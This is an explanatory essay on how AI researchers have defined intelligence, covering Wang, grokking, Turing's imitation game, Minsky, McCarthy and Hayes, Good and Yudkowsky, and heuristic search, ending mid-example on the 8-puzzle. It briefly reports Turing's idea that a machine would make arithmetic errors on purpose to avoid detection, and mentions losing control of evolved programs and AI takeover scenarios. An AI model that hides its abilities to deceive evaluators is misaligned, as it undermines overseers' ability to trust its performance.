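# What counts as intelligence in AI research: definitions, heuristics, understanding and general intelligence

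## What does it mean to define intelligence?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines with some of the mental abilities of people. Its researchers have worked since the 1950s without agreeing on what intelligence is. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang cites a 2018 survey that found hundreds of definitions. The disagreement matters in practice because people who mean different things by the word are unlikely to agree on how to build an intelligent machine, how to test one, or what would count as progress.

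Wang distinguishes dictionary definitions from working definitions. A dictionary definition describes how people already use a word. Such a definition of AI is easy to give but not much help, since AI in this sense is whatever AI researchers do. A working definition is a proposal for how to use the word, and so it sets the goal of a research project. Wang thinks everyone who builds AI has a working definition, even those who consider the debate a waste of time, because it shows in what they choose to build and how they score it.

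### Four kinds of definition

Take a ten-year-old who divides 4,235 by 7 and writes 605. Is she good at division?

By a behavioural definition, she is intelligent as long as she keeps giving such answers. The evidence is what she wrote on the page, and what went on in her head doesn't matter.

If we define intelligence by its inner mechanism, it matters how someone reaches an answer. A student who gives the right answer to a long division problem may have worked through the steps, remembered the answer from last week, or guessed and multiplied back until something fitted. Her written answer is the same in all three cases, so someone who defines ability by mechanism will want to see her rough work.

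Definitions based on understanding require more than a sound method, because a pupil can carry out every step of long division without knowing why it works. A pupil who understands the method can explain, when dividing 4,235 by 7, that 42 hundreds shared among seven gives 6 hundreds each, and that the answer, 605, has a zero in the middle because 3 tens are too few to give each share a whole ten. If she drops the zero and writes 65, she will notice that the answer is far too small. A good part of the philosophy of AI is about the disputed question of exactly what she has that the other pupil lacks.

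The last kind is based on speed of learning. Suppose two pupils now get the same marks, but one needed three worked examples and the other needed three hundred. On this view the first is more intelligent, but only if they started with the same knowledge, because a child who already knew her times tables had less to learn.

Wang's notation makes some of this more precise. He describes any agent, human or machine, by three sequences: its percepts *P* (what comes in), its internal states *S*, and its actions *A*. A behavioural definition requires the machine's *P* and *A* to resemble a human's. The strictest definition by mechanism, which Wang calls structural, requires *S* to resemble a human's as well, so that the machine goes through the same changes as a brain. Speed of learning would be the rate at which *A* improves as *P* accumulates. Understanding is harder to place because people disagree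 about whether it is a fact about *S*, *A*, or neither.

### Level and breadth

A pocket calculator gets every division right by a reliable method and never learns anything. It is better at arithmetic than any human, but most people, as Wang remarks, do not call an arithmetic program intelligent.

A system's level is how well it does a task, and its breadth is how many different tasks it can do. Neither can be inferred from the other. The calculator works at a superhuman level but has almost no breadth, so its ability is narrow. The ten-year-old is worse at division, but she can also follow a story, find her way home and argue a point, so her ability is general.

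Some names for researchers' goals refer to level of ability, such as "human-level AI", and others to breadth, such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). AGI means a machine with broad rather than narrow ability, usually in comparison with humans. Authors differ on how broad the ability must be and which humans to compare it with, so the term needs to be attributed to a particular author, especially in the 2026 claims that AGI has arrived. Researchers also disagree about what breadth consists of. According to Wang, many AGI researchers hold that general-purpose and special-purpose systems differ in kind, and reject the view that a general system is a large collection of narrow ones. If they are right, adding more narrow skills will never produce a general system.

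### Algorithms, heuristics and networks that learn

An algorithm is a finite procedure, fixed in advance, that produces the right output for any valid input. Long division is an algorithm, so a pupil who follows it without mistakes will always get the right answer.

A heuristic is a rule that usually makes a problem easier to solve but does not guarantee a correct or best answer. For example, rounding 4,235 to 4,200 makes it easier to divide by 7 and gives an estimate of 600. Many early AI programs used heuristics to decide which steps towards a solution to try first.

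In both cases a person can write the rule down. A neural network instead learns from examples, called training data. It is a program made of many simple units, usually in layers, that pass numbers to one another. Its behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. No programmer chooses those values. During training, a second program feeds the network examples, compares its outputs with the right answers, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, often repeating this millions of times.

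Good results on the training data prove little, because the network may have memorised the answers. Researchers therefore keep some examples out of training and use them as test data. A network generalises if it is right on cases outside its training data.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on division in clock arithmetic, where the numbers start again at 0 after 96. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because twice 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1. There are 9,312 such problems. The researchers trained the networks on half of them and held back the rest. A network that had only memorised the training half would get all of it right, but would get about one in 97 of the held-back problems right, the same as guessing. A network that answers the held-back problems correctly has learned something about how this arithmetic works.

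### The word "grok"

The title of that paper comes from "grok", a Martian verb Robert Heinlein coined in his 1961 science fiction novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*. It literally means "to drink", but the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Grok* entry explains that the novel nearly always uses it as a metaphor for deep intuitive or spiritual understanding. One passage describes understanding something "so thoroughly that the observer becomes a part of the observed". Science fiction fans quickly adopted the word, followed by counterculture writers in the late 1960s. It is now an ordinary English word that has lost most of its mystical sense, and Merriam-Webster's *grok* (2023) entry defines it as understanding something "both profoundly and intuitively".

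Programmers were especially fond of the word *grok*. According to the Jargon File, a long-running glossary of hacker slang, someone who knows the programming language LISP can write code in it when necessary, but someone who groks LISP has absorbed its spirit and sees programming differently as a result. The entry also gives a much weaker sense for programs. A compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for the machine) groks a language feature if it can handle it, which may amount to "merely sufficient understanding". Hackers therefore meant more than competence when they said a person grokked something, but often only competence when they said a program did. Arguments about machine understanding are roughly about whether that double standard is fair.

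In machine learning, "grokking" is a network's late and often abrupt change from fitting only its training data to being right on unseen data. Anyone with a graph of the network's test scores can check whether this happened. It doesn't by itself show that the network groks in Heinlein's sense, since a network could in principle learn to fill in the whole division table and still lack whatever the novel's Martians had. The name of the chatbot Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is a third use of the word.

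### What makes a working definition good

Anyone may propose a definition of intelligence, but Wang thinks some definitions are better than others. He borrows his standards from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who faced a similar problem with the word "probability" in 1950. Carnap wanted a definition to be similar to common usage, exact, fruitful and simple.

To be similar to the everyday concept, a definition of intelligence must include ordinary human beings and exclude calculators. It must also be possible for nonhumans to meet it, because otherwise "machine intelligence" would be a contradiction. An exact definition draws a sharp boundary or, if intelligence comes in degrees, provides some way of finding the degree. Exactness is therefore a reason not to define intelligence by "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness" unless those terms are defined first, which is no easier. A fruitful definition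 helps a builder decide which features of the human mind a machine has to reproduce and which it can leave out. A simple definition picks out a few essential features from which others follow.

A definition that does better on one of these often does worse on another. Defining intelligence by the problems a system can solve can be made fairly exact, and engineers like it, but it doesn't match common usage. People rarely call it intelligent to try every possibility in turn, even where this solves the problem perfectly. Counting only the problems that nothing but a human mind can solve would be closer to common usage. But then a problem would drop off the list as soon as a machine solved it, as in the old joke that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", and researchers couldn't use the definition as a target.

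Learning is another example. Machine learning researchers commonly define it as using one algorithm (the learning procedure) to produce another (the trained model). Wang grants that this definition is exact, simple and productive in many areas, but he thinks it covers only a restricted version of human learning.

Wang's own proposal also has a drawback. In his definition, a system that processes information is intelligent if it can adapt to its surroundings even though it has too little knowledge and too few resources, so that it has to do what it can with its past experience. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is an ability that never changes, however impressive, so a calculator has no intelligence at all rather than a little. But adaptation refers to the attempt, not the outcome. A system that adjusts sensibly to its experience is behaving intelligently even if it then does worse because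 the world has changed. In a stable environment, a fixed program may outperform an adaptive system, and many people would find it odd to call the weaker performer the intelligent one. Wang accepts this because he wants a definition that designers can use to decide what to build.

Wang concedes that the weights on the four criteria are subjective, so two careful researchers can apply the same standards and arrive at different definitions. They can then disagree about whether a machine could become far more intelligent than any human, even if they agree on every fact about the machine. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, Wang calls this outcome possibly inevitable, because the set machines can solve keeps growing while the human set stays roughly the same. If intelligence is a set of principles for coping with too little knowledge and time, a machine might follow them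 with more power than humans have, but Wang sees no room for a higher kind of intelligence.

### When only the word is in dispute

Philosophers call an argument like that a verbal dispute. In William James's classic example, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. People can disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel while agreeing about where both of them were. He does if going round means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then at its side, then behind it.

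The philosopher David Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, offers a way to detect disputes that are only about words. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence they still disagree about, where settling that disagreement would settle at least part of the original one. If they find one, the dispute was about more than the word, and they can argue about that sentence instead. If they find none, the dispute was probably about the word. For example, people who disagree over whether a defendant is a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he used the knife. People who disagree over whether Pluto is a planet may have trouble finding a remaining disagreement once they drop the word "planet".

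Chalmers uses subscripts for questions of the form "What is X?" Suppose one teacher thinks intelligence is getting the answers right and another thinks it is learning fast. We can call these intelligence₁ and intelligence₂. A pupil who needed three hundred examples to get the answers right has plenty of intelligence₁ and less intelligence₂, and both teachers can accept this. They may have nothing more to discuss, or they may still disagree about which of the two better predicts how she will do in algebra next year, and that question has an answer. Similarly, two AI researchers who stop using the word "intelligent" may still disagree about whether a system will cope with problems unlike its training data, or whether it has one general method or thousands of narrow rules. They can investigate both questions with experiments.

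Chalmers presents the method as a heuristic, in the sense above, and it is known to fail when people still disagree but have no other terms for stating their disagreement. For example, two people may agree on every other fact about an act but disagree about whether it was right. Once every moral term is banned, they can no longer say what they disagree about, though few would call their dispute verbal. In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, a set of lecture slides, Chalmers calls such concepts bedrock. He includes consciousness and certain normative concepts, but does not list intelligence. Understanding is harder to classify because it depends on what the speaker means. If understanding division means being able to explain it and catch one's own mistakes, banning the word turns the question into several testable ones. If it means a conscious experience of seeing why division works,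 banning the word leads to a question about consciousness, which the method cannot break down further.

Verbal disputes sometimes have practical consequences. Chalmers notes that laws and contracts can depend on the meaning of a word. The parties to a contract that mentioned "general intelligence", for example, would have good reason to argue over its definition.

One can also remove the word "intelligence" from an explanation and see whether anything is lost. *The Futility of Intelligence*, a post by XiXiDu on the internet forum LessWrong, does this with the claim that an AI will take over the world by using its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology. Saying only that the AI will take over the world by inventing nanotechnology leads to the same predictions, and so does replacing "intelligence" with "magic". XiXiDu concludes that the word often explains nothing when people offer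 it as an explanation.

The best reply came from another contributor, Yvain, who compared "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast is informative, since it might have won because it had a head start or lazy rivals. Similarly, saying that General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent rules out larger numbers, better weapons and luck as the explanation. A third participant answered that luck is harder to rule out than it sounds, because one in sixteen evenly matched generals will win four battles in a row by chance and may well attribute it to genius. This participant also doubted that brilliance at war carries over to much else. Yvain replied that a dog would make a terrible general, chess player and mathematician, and that reading military theory to it would not help.

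The dog example seems to show that the word "intelligence" can carry information. Someone who knows only that humans are more intelligent than dogs can predict which will win at games neither has played before. XiXiDu's follow-up, *Reply to Yvain on ‘The Futility of Intelligence’*, argues more narrowly that the concept is too vague to support an estimate of how likely an AI is to have an advantage, or how large the advantage would be. The dog example does not answer this objection. Such an estimate requires a definition that comes with a scale, and counting problems solved gives a different scale from measuring speed of learning.

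## How did the early AI researchers define intelligence?

### A game in place of a definition

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about a game, instead of defining "machine" and "think". In his opening paragraph, he rejected defining these words by how people use them, because a Gallup poll could then settle the question, which he called absurd.

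Three people play the imitation game. A man and a woman sit out of sight, and an interrogator, who knows them only as X and Y, questions them and reads their typed answers to decide which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine takes the man's part, and Turing's new question is whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, he gives the woman's part to a man. Most people now know a simpler form of the game, in which a judge has to tell a computer from a human. According to Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, Turing's earlier paper *Intelligent Machinery* already contains a restricted version.

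Because the answers are typed, the interrogator can't see or hear the players but can ask about any subject. In one sample exchange, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, the solution to a chess problem, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the answer to the sum comes back as 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't mention the error, but he says later that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would give it away.

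It is a little odd for a test of intelligence to reward a machine for hiding an ability. Turing knew of a more general version of this problem. A machine could lose the game by doing something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that we needn't worry about it if some machine does play well. Winning the game is therefore at most a sufficient condition for intelligence, since a machine that loses may still be intelligent.

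Not everyone thought it was sufficient either. Geoffrey Jefferson, a brain surgeon, had said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote sonnets because of emotions it felt. Turing answered that by this standard nobody can know that anyone else thinks, and that in practice we follow "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He also compared the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it by rote. In his example, an examiner asks a poet why a sonnet says "a summer's day" and not "a spring day". The poet replies that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the poet says that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep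 giving answers like these.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. Random guessing would be right half the time. The 70 per cent figure is what Turing expected by the year 2000. People sometimes treat it as the pass mark, but the rules of the game set a different standard. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that interrogators in five-minute games took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it had instructions to adopt a persona, so they identified it correctly 27 per cent of the time.

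Turing's second prediction, which gets less attention, was that by the end of the twentieth century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but this prediction was about how people would use words, and a Gallup poll would be a good way to check it.

Turing's imitation game puts no conditions on what happens inside the machine. He wanted to allow machines whose own builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, and he expected such machines because programming one entirely by hand would take too long. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to program a machine to play the game, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He suggested instead writing a much simpler program that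 simulates a child's mind and then educating it, partly by rewards and punishments. The teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside the machine. In the same passage, Turing comes closest to defining intelligence by its mechanism. He says that intelligent behaviour is presumably a slight departure from the completely disciplined behaviour of ordinary computation, but not one large enough to make the behaviour random.

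The first programmers to take up Turing's game narrowed it. In *AI Turns Fifty*, the historian Roberto Cordeschi (2007) describes a program that Anthony Oettinger wrote in Cambridge in the early 1950s, which simulated a child sent out shopping. It tried shops at random until it found the article it wanted, and remembered what each shop stocked so that it could go straight to the right one next time. Oettinger thought his programs could pass restricted versions of the game. But Maurice Wilkes, whose group had built the computer, had held that a program would have to be able to learn any subject to simulate human behaviour. Cordeschi thinks Wilkes was probably closer to what Turing meant, but the restricted reading became popular in AI, and a test meant to cover almost every field of human endeavour became a way of scoring programs on one task at a time.

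### Features a programmer could describe

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), a request to hold a two-month summer workshop for ten men. They based the project on the conjecture that people can, in principle, describe learning and every other feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves.

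This is a list of abilities, and the proposal doesn't explain what makes them all features of one thing. The closest it comes to a definition is a sentence, quoted by Cordeschi, that sets the goal of getting machines to do what we would call intelligent in a human being. Cordeschi points out that Oettinger had used nearly the same definition in 1952. The definition is convenient because researchers can start work on chess or geometry without a theory of the mind. But it also counts a pocket calculator as intelligent, since we would call someone who could instantly multiply ten-digit numbers extraordinarily clever.

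The conjecture can be read in two ways. McCarthy and colleagues may have meant that researchers would describe each feature of intelligence and then program it, as most AI research did for the next few decades. But they also listed networks of artificial neurons among their topics, and asked how to arrange such neurons so that they form concepts. This suggests a second reading, in which describing the learning procedure is enough. A network that learns to recognise faces supports the conjecture only on this second reading, because researchers have precisely described how to train it but not how to recognise a face.

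The proposal influenced AI research more through the people it brought together than through its definition of intelligence. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, Arthur Samuel and Oliver Selfridge came to Dartmouth in 1956. Cordeschi recounts that the main centres of American AI research then formed around Newell and Simon at Carnegie Mellon, Marvin Minsky at MIT and John McCarthy at Stanford.

### A label that retreats

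Five years after the workshop, Minsky (1961) surveyed the field's progress in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* and found no generally accepted theory of intelligence. He sorted the work into five problems: search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. He noted only near the end that he had discussed nothing he could isolate as intelligence. He was confident that programmers would eventually build excellent problem solvers by combining the tricks in his survey, and that intelligence would not be found in any one of them.

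Minsky explained that a program has no central part where its intelligence is located. Its high-level routines only decide which lower-level routine to run next, and the lower-level routines do the actual work through loops of trivial operations. He compared looking for intelligence in them to repeating a common word until it loses its meaning. He concluded that what intelligence really is was more a question of aesthetics or dignity than of engineering. To him, the word meant little more than "performances which we happen to respect, but do not understand". He saw "depth" in mathematics as similar, because a theorem tends to look trivial once one really understands its proof.

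If he was right, intelligence depends partly on who is looking. A visitor can see intelligence in a chess program that its author sees as a set of loops. Researchers trying to build intelligence would also find that their own programs no longer counted as intelligent to them, since a programmer usually has to understand how to do a task before writing a program that does it.

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"*, by the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport, collects several versions of this idea. In 1971 Donald Michie reported a suggestion by B. Raphael that AI is a collective name for problems we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer. In 1985 another contributor to the collection defined AI as the attempt to solve problems that have no known efficient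 solution but that some intelligence can solve efficiently, such as recognising animal faces in pictures. Computers now do that routinely, so by his definition it is no longer an AI problem. An engineer at Sun Microsystems recalled in 1994 that windows, menus and the mouse had once counted as AI, because a menu is a list of words that the computer understands.

The AI effect is harmless as a way of naming a research field. Philosophy also lost physics and psychology when they became separate sciences. The effect matters more when people use it to judge a machine. Someone who believed that good chess required broad intelligence might see a machine with no other ability play it well, and fairly conclude that she was wrong about chess. It is unfair, however, to refuse to call a machine intelligent just because one can follow its method. Turing described this second attitude in 1950, writing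 that explaining how a machine could do something seldom impressed people because they thought any mechanical method was "really rather base".

By the unfair standard of the second attitude, a mathematician would stop being intelligent once neuroscientists worked out exactly how she finds her proofs. Minsky concluded instead that we shouldn't deny that computers think merely because we can't find where they do it. He thought we may not be able to find such a place in people either, and that once we understand our own programs, "the feeling of mystery (and self-approbation) will weaken".

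The leading AI systems in 2026 are neural networks, and their makers mostly can't explain how they work. Under Minsky's definition, this makes them much better candidates for performances that we respect but do not understand than any program of 1961 was. In a footnote, Minsky contrasted research on such networks, in which researchers tried to see how far they could get with little built in, with "artificial intelligence", in which they used everything they knew to build the most powerful systems they could. He expected that the networks would "never threaten to compete" in problem-solving power.

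### Knowing the world and deciding what to do

By the end of the 1960s, McCarthy wanted a definition that a designer could work from. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) agreed that winning Turing's game would be enough for general intelligence, but they wanted the machine to fool a sophisticated observer for half an hour, rather than the five minutes in Turing's forecast. They thought the game was a bad target because it would lead researchers to imitate human laziness and arithmetic mistakes. They also considered a purely behavioural definition, that a machine is intelligent if it solves problems that require intelligence in humans, but found it too vague.

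They proposed instead that an entity is intelligent if it meets four conditions. It must have an adequate model of the world, including mathematics and its own goals. It must be clever enough to use that model to answer a wide variety of questions, such as what will happen next or what will happen if it takes a certain action. It must be able to get more information from outside when it needs to. It must also be able to carry out the tasks its goals demand, as far as its physical abilities allow.

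McCarthy and Hayes then divided intelligence into two parts. The epistemological part represents the world in such a form that the solution to a problem follows from the facts. The heuristic part finds the solution and decides what to do. Suppose a robot has to post a parcel before the post office closes at five. If it has recorded where the parcel and the post office are, how long the walk takes and that a carried parcel moves with its carrier, then the right plan follows from what it knows. It may still never find that plan among the thousands of other things it could do. A robot that searches well but doesn't know that a carried parcel moves with its carrier will also fail, because the plan doesn't follow from what it knows.

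To separate the epistemological part of intelligence from the heuristic part, McCarthy and Hayes described a machine they called the Missouri program, after the motto "Show me". A person gives the program a proof that some plan will achieve a goal, and the program checks each step. If every step is correct, it carries out the plan. Because it never looks for a plan itself, it needs the whole epistemological part and none of the heuristic part. Most AI research up to then had been on the heuristic part, so McCarthy and Hayes devoted their paper to the epistemological part.

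A true description of the world may be useless. A description of everything as particles acting on one another might be correct, but nobody could use it to record that dogs chase cats, or that John's telephone number is 321-7580. McCarthy and Hayes wanted a language that could express the facts a person or machine actually has, and they chose formal logic. They conceded that philosophers had not agreed about knowledge in 2,500 years, but thought that having to write a program would rule out most of the options.

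On his website, McCarthy calls the paper the basic one on situation calculus, a logical notation for saying what is true in a situation and what an action changes. The paper also introduced the frame problem, which is how to tell a machine what an action leaves unchanged without listing everything. For example, carrying a parcel out of a house doesn't change the color of the walls, but a program that reasons by logic needs a fact or rule from which to infer that.

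McCarthy and Hayes acknowledged risks in their definition. People may be wrong to think that they reason from facts, since the belief rests on introspection, and something might behave intelligently without being organised this way. They still called their approach the "best bet". They also considered letting programs mutate and compete in a demanding environment until intelligence evolved. They wrote that this might work but seemed dangerous, because the designer would not understand what made such a program intelligent and might lose control of it. Turing had been happy to accept machines whose builders could not explain them, but McCarthy and Hayes saw such machines as a reason to understand intelligence first.

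### Symbols, goals and the ultraintelligent machine

Newell and Simon, who had written some of the best-known early problem-solving programs, turned the idea of representing the world in symbols into a scientific hypothesis. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they defined a physical symbol system as a machine that combines symbols into expressions and has processes for making, changing, copying and destroying those expressions. An expression can stand for an object or for a procedure that the machine can carry out. Their physical symbol system hypothesis holds that being such a system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action.

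"Sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough symbol system so that it acts with general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a human being, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. By general intelligent action Newell and Simon meant behaviour of about the same scope as a human's, suited to the system's ends and adapted to its environment, within limits of speed and complexity. So they defined intelligence by behaviour, and made a separate claim that symbol systems produce that behaviour. This is better than writing symbols into the definition, because it allows the claim to be false. If a neural network showed general intelligence and contained nothing that worked like a symbol, the necessity claim would be wrong. It is hard to agree on what "works like a symbol" means, because every network that runs on a digital computer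 manipulates symbols at the hardware level, and Newell and Simon surely meant more than that.

McCarthy later gave a much shorter definition than his 1969 one. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers he kept on his website until 2007, he described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. The word "computational" excludes physical strength and speed. The new definition no longer mentions a world model or compares intelligence with that of people, and McCarthy allowed that animals and some machines have intelligence of various kinds and degrees. But he wrote that there was "not yet" a solid definition that did not relate intelligence to human intelligence, because researchers could not yet say in general which computational procedures they wanted to call intelligent.

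The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, defined a level of intelligence without defining intelligence itself. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he described an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

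Good's definition is stricter than his argument requires. A machine that was bad at poetry but better than any engineer at designing machines could start the same process. The argument also depends on each improvement making the next one easier, or at least not much harder, which no definition can guarantee. If each improvement were ten times as hard for the machines as the one before, the process could stall.

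### Generality gets a name of its own

McCarthy and Hayes complained in 1969 that the people who had tried to program "general intelligence" meant different things by it, and that none of them had got far even by their own standards. Most researchers went on to narrower problems. Around 2000 a small group wanted to return to the original goal and needed a new name for it because "AI" no longer identified it. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were then editing a book of such work under the title *Real AI*, with "Artificial General Intelligence" in the subtitle. It came out in 2007 as *Artificial General Intelligence*. Goertzel has credited the phrase to Shane Legg, a former colleague. It later emerged that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used it in 1997, in a paper on military technology. Goertzel used the phrase to distinguish such work from programs built for one kind of task, without specifying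 how general a system has to be.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, also contributed to the book, and his definition of intelligence changed considerably over the next few years. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) defined human intelligence by its structure, as a "supersystem" of many specialised parts that depend on one another. A part can be essential to an ability without being specialised for it, as the heart is to running down prey. He arranged the parts of a mind in five levels: code, sensory modalities such as vision, concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

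Yudkowsky blamed much of AI's past failure on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain the mind as a few equations explain motion. He thought each new project had picked one feature of the brain, such as logic or parallel processing, and expected everything else to follow from it. Neural networks were an example. They could learn almost any sufficiently easy task, but he called this "genericity" and denied that it made them generally intelligent.

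Yudkowsky also explains what all these parts are for, in four steps of increasing difficulty. A gardener's mind must first match what she senses, such as the cold. Then it must predict frost tonight. Next it must choose between actions by their results, so she brings the tomato plants indoors. Finally, it must reason backwards from the tomatoes she wants in August to the seeds she must sow in March. Yudkowsky holds that intelligence in the fully human sense requires this last ability.

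By 2008, Yudkowsky had come to define intelligence by its purpose. He explains in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that he had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection, which both produce complicated designs, and had seen only how they differed. He then tried to write a science fiction story about a physical device that makes a chosen outcome happen without any thinking. This third example let him see that all three are optimisation processes, meaning that each "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

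This resembles McCarthy's ability to achieve goals, but Yudkowsky thought the difference mattered. Talking about goals makes people imagine someone who wants something, so it seems natural to ask whether a clever enough machine would see that its goals were foolish. People are less likely to ask this about a device described only as making some futures happen and not others. The change is consistent with his attack on physics envy, because a thing can have very complicated machinery inside even if what it does is simple to describe. For example, "staying in the air" is a short definition of flight, but it isn't enough to build an aeroplane from.

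One of the readers who objected in the comments, Roko, denied that every mind works by optimising. His counterexample was a tiny program that switches the world from state A to state B and back for ever, and doesn't seem to be steering towards either. A commenter called Shane replied that it is steering towards a history in which A and B alternate. Roko answered that if whole histories count as targets, then whatever a thing does, it succeeds at producing that exact history, so the idea excludes nothing. Yudkowsky replied that humans are not tidy optimisers and that not all minds are good ones, but that the insight still held.

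Roko's point is a good objection to the bare phrase about squeezing the future, because a ball in a bowl squeezes its future into one spot at the bottom and nobody considers it intelligent. Yudkowsky partly addressed the problem that autumn in another post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, by requiring an order of preference over outcomes. If there are *N* possible outcomes and *n* of them are at least as good as the one that happened, the optimisation power is log₂(*N*/*n*) bits. For example, if a gardener's plot could end up in 1,024 equally likely ways and she gets the fourth best, she has exerted log₂(256), or 8 bits, because chance would do as well only once in 256 tries on average. The measure is meaningful only if there is independent evidence of what she wanted, since someone who infers her preferences from whatever grew can inflate the score.

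Natural selection would still score very well, since only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange the matter in an eye would produce a working eye. Yudkowsky did not want to call evolution intelligent, or a beaver that builds excellent dams and nothing else. In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, he therefore added that intelligence must work across many domains and do so efficiently, with efficiency measured as optimisation power divided by the resources used. Evolution is inefficient in this sense because it took hundreds of millions of years to produce eyes. He left open how to combine years, energy and computing steps into a single measure of resources.

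## What are heuristics, and can intelligence be built from them?

### Too many possibilities

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. A program that examines every sequence of three moves for each side has to check 35⁶ of them, or about 1.8 billion. At a billion sequences a second, this takes about two seconds. Looking five moves ahead for each side takes 32 days, and looking seven ahead takes about 130,000 years. A game of 40 moves a side gives roughly 10¹²³ sequences, and a program running at this speed since the Big Bang would have examined fewer than 10²⁷ of them.

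This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. Each extra step multiplies the number of possibilities, so better hardware doesn't help much. A computer a thousand times as fast could search only about one move further for each side in the same time. There are too many possibilities for blind search, which tries them in a fixed order whether or not they look promising. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon named one version of blind search the British Museum algorithm, because it seemed about as sensible as hoping that monkeys at typewriters would reproduce the museum's books.

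### What counts as a heuristic

People play decent chess without examining billions of positions, so they must have some way of ignoring nearly all of them. The mathematician George Pólya, who taught Newell at Stanford, had collected rules of thumb for solving mathematical problems in *How to Solve It* (1945). For example, he advised readers who were stuck to solve an easier related problem first, or to work backwards from what they wanted to prove. Newell, Shaw and Simon adopted his word "heuristic" for a process that may solve a problem but isn't guaranteed to.

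In his 1961 survey, Minsky used the word differently, for any method that makes a problem solver more efficient. A rule can fit one of these definitions and not the other. Choosing chess moves by tossing a coin carries no guarantee, but it doesn't help either. Other rules greatly speed up a search and still guarantee the best answer. Romanycia and Pelletier (1985), in *What is a heuristic?*, found that this confusion was widespread. Most heuristics have several features, and researchers had picked different ones as essential, so they disagreed about which methods were heuristics.

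Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, defines a heuristic for one problem as an algorithm for a different but related problem, whose solution is good enough for the first. For example, a pupil who rounds before dividing gets exactly the right answer to an easier problem, which is good enough if she only wants an estimate. By this definition, a computer can use heuristics even though everything it does follows an algorithm.

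So no procedure is a heuristic in itself. Newell (1983) made much the same point in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*. The distinction between heuristics and other procedures is hard to state technically because it depends on which problem the procedure is meant to solve and on what its user knows. The distinction still caused friction in the field's first decade. Engineers thought a programmer should study a problem, find the best solution and program that, and they found it odd or even frivolous to give a machine half-baked rules.

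*The Nature of Heuristics*, a paper by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, suggests that rough rules work because the world is continuous, in the sense that if a heuristic helped in one situation, similar heuristics will probably help in similar situations. This also suggests that heuristics will fail when two situations look alike but differ in something that matters.

### Searching in a good order

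The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles in a three-by-three frame, with one empty square. A move slides a neighbouring tile into the gap. Suppose the goal is to have the tiles in order, with the gap at the bottom right, and the puzzle starts like this:

```
1 2 3
_ 4 6
7 5 8
```

The distance heuristic counts how many squares each tile is from its place, across and down, and adds these up. Here the 4, the 5 and the 8 are each one square away, so the total, *h*, is 3. Let *g* be the number of moves made so far. Then *f* = *g* + *h* is an estimate of how long a solution passing through this board will be. The program keeps a list of boards it has reached but not yet explored, and always explores the one with the lowest *f*. There are three possible first moves:

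| Move | *g* | *h* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide 4 left | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Slide 1 down | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Slide 7 up | 1 | 4 | 5 |

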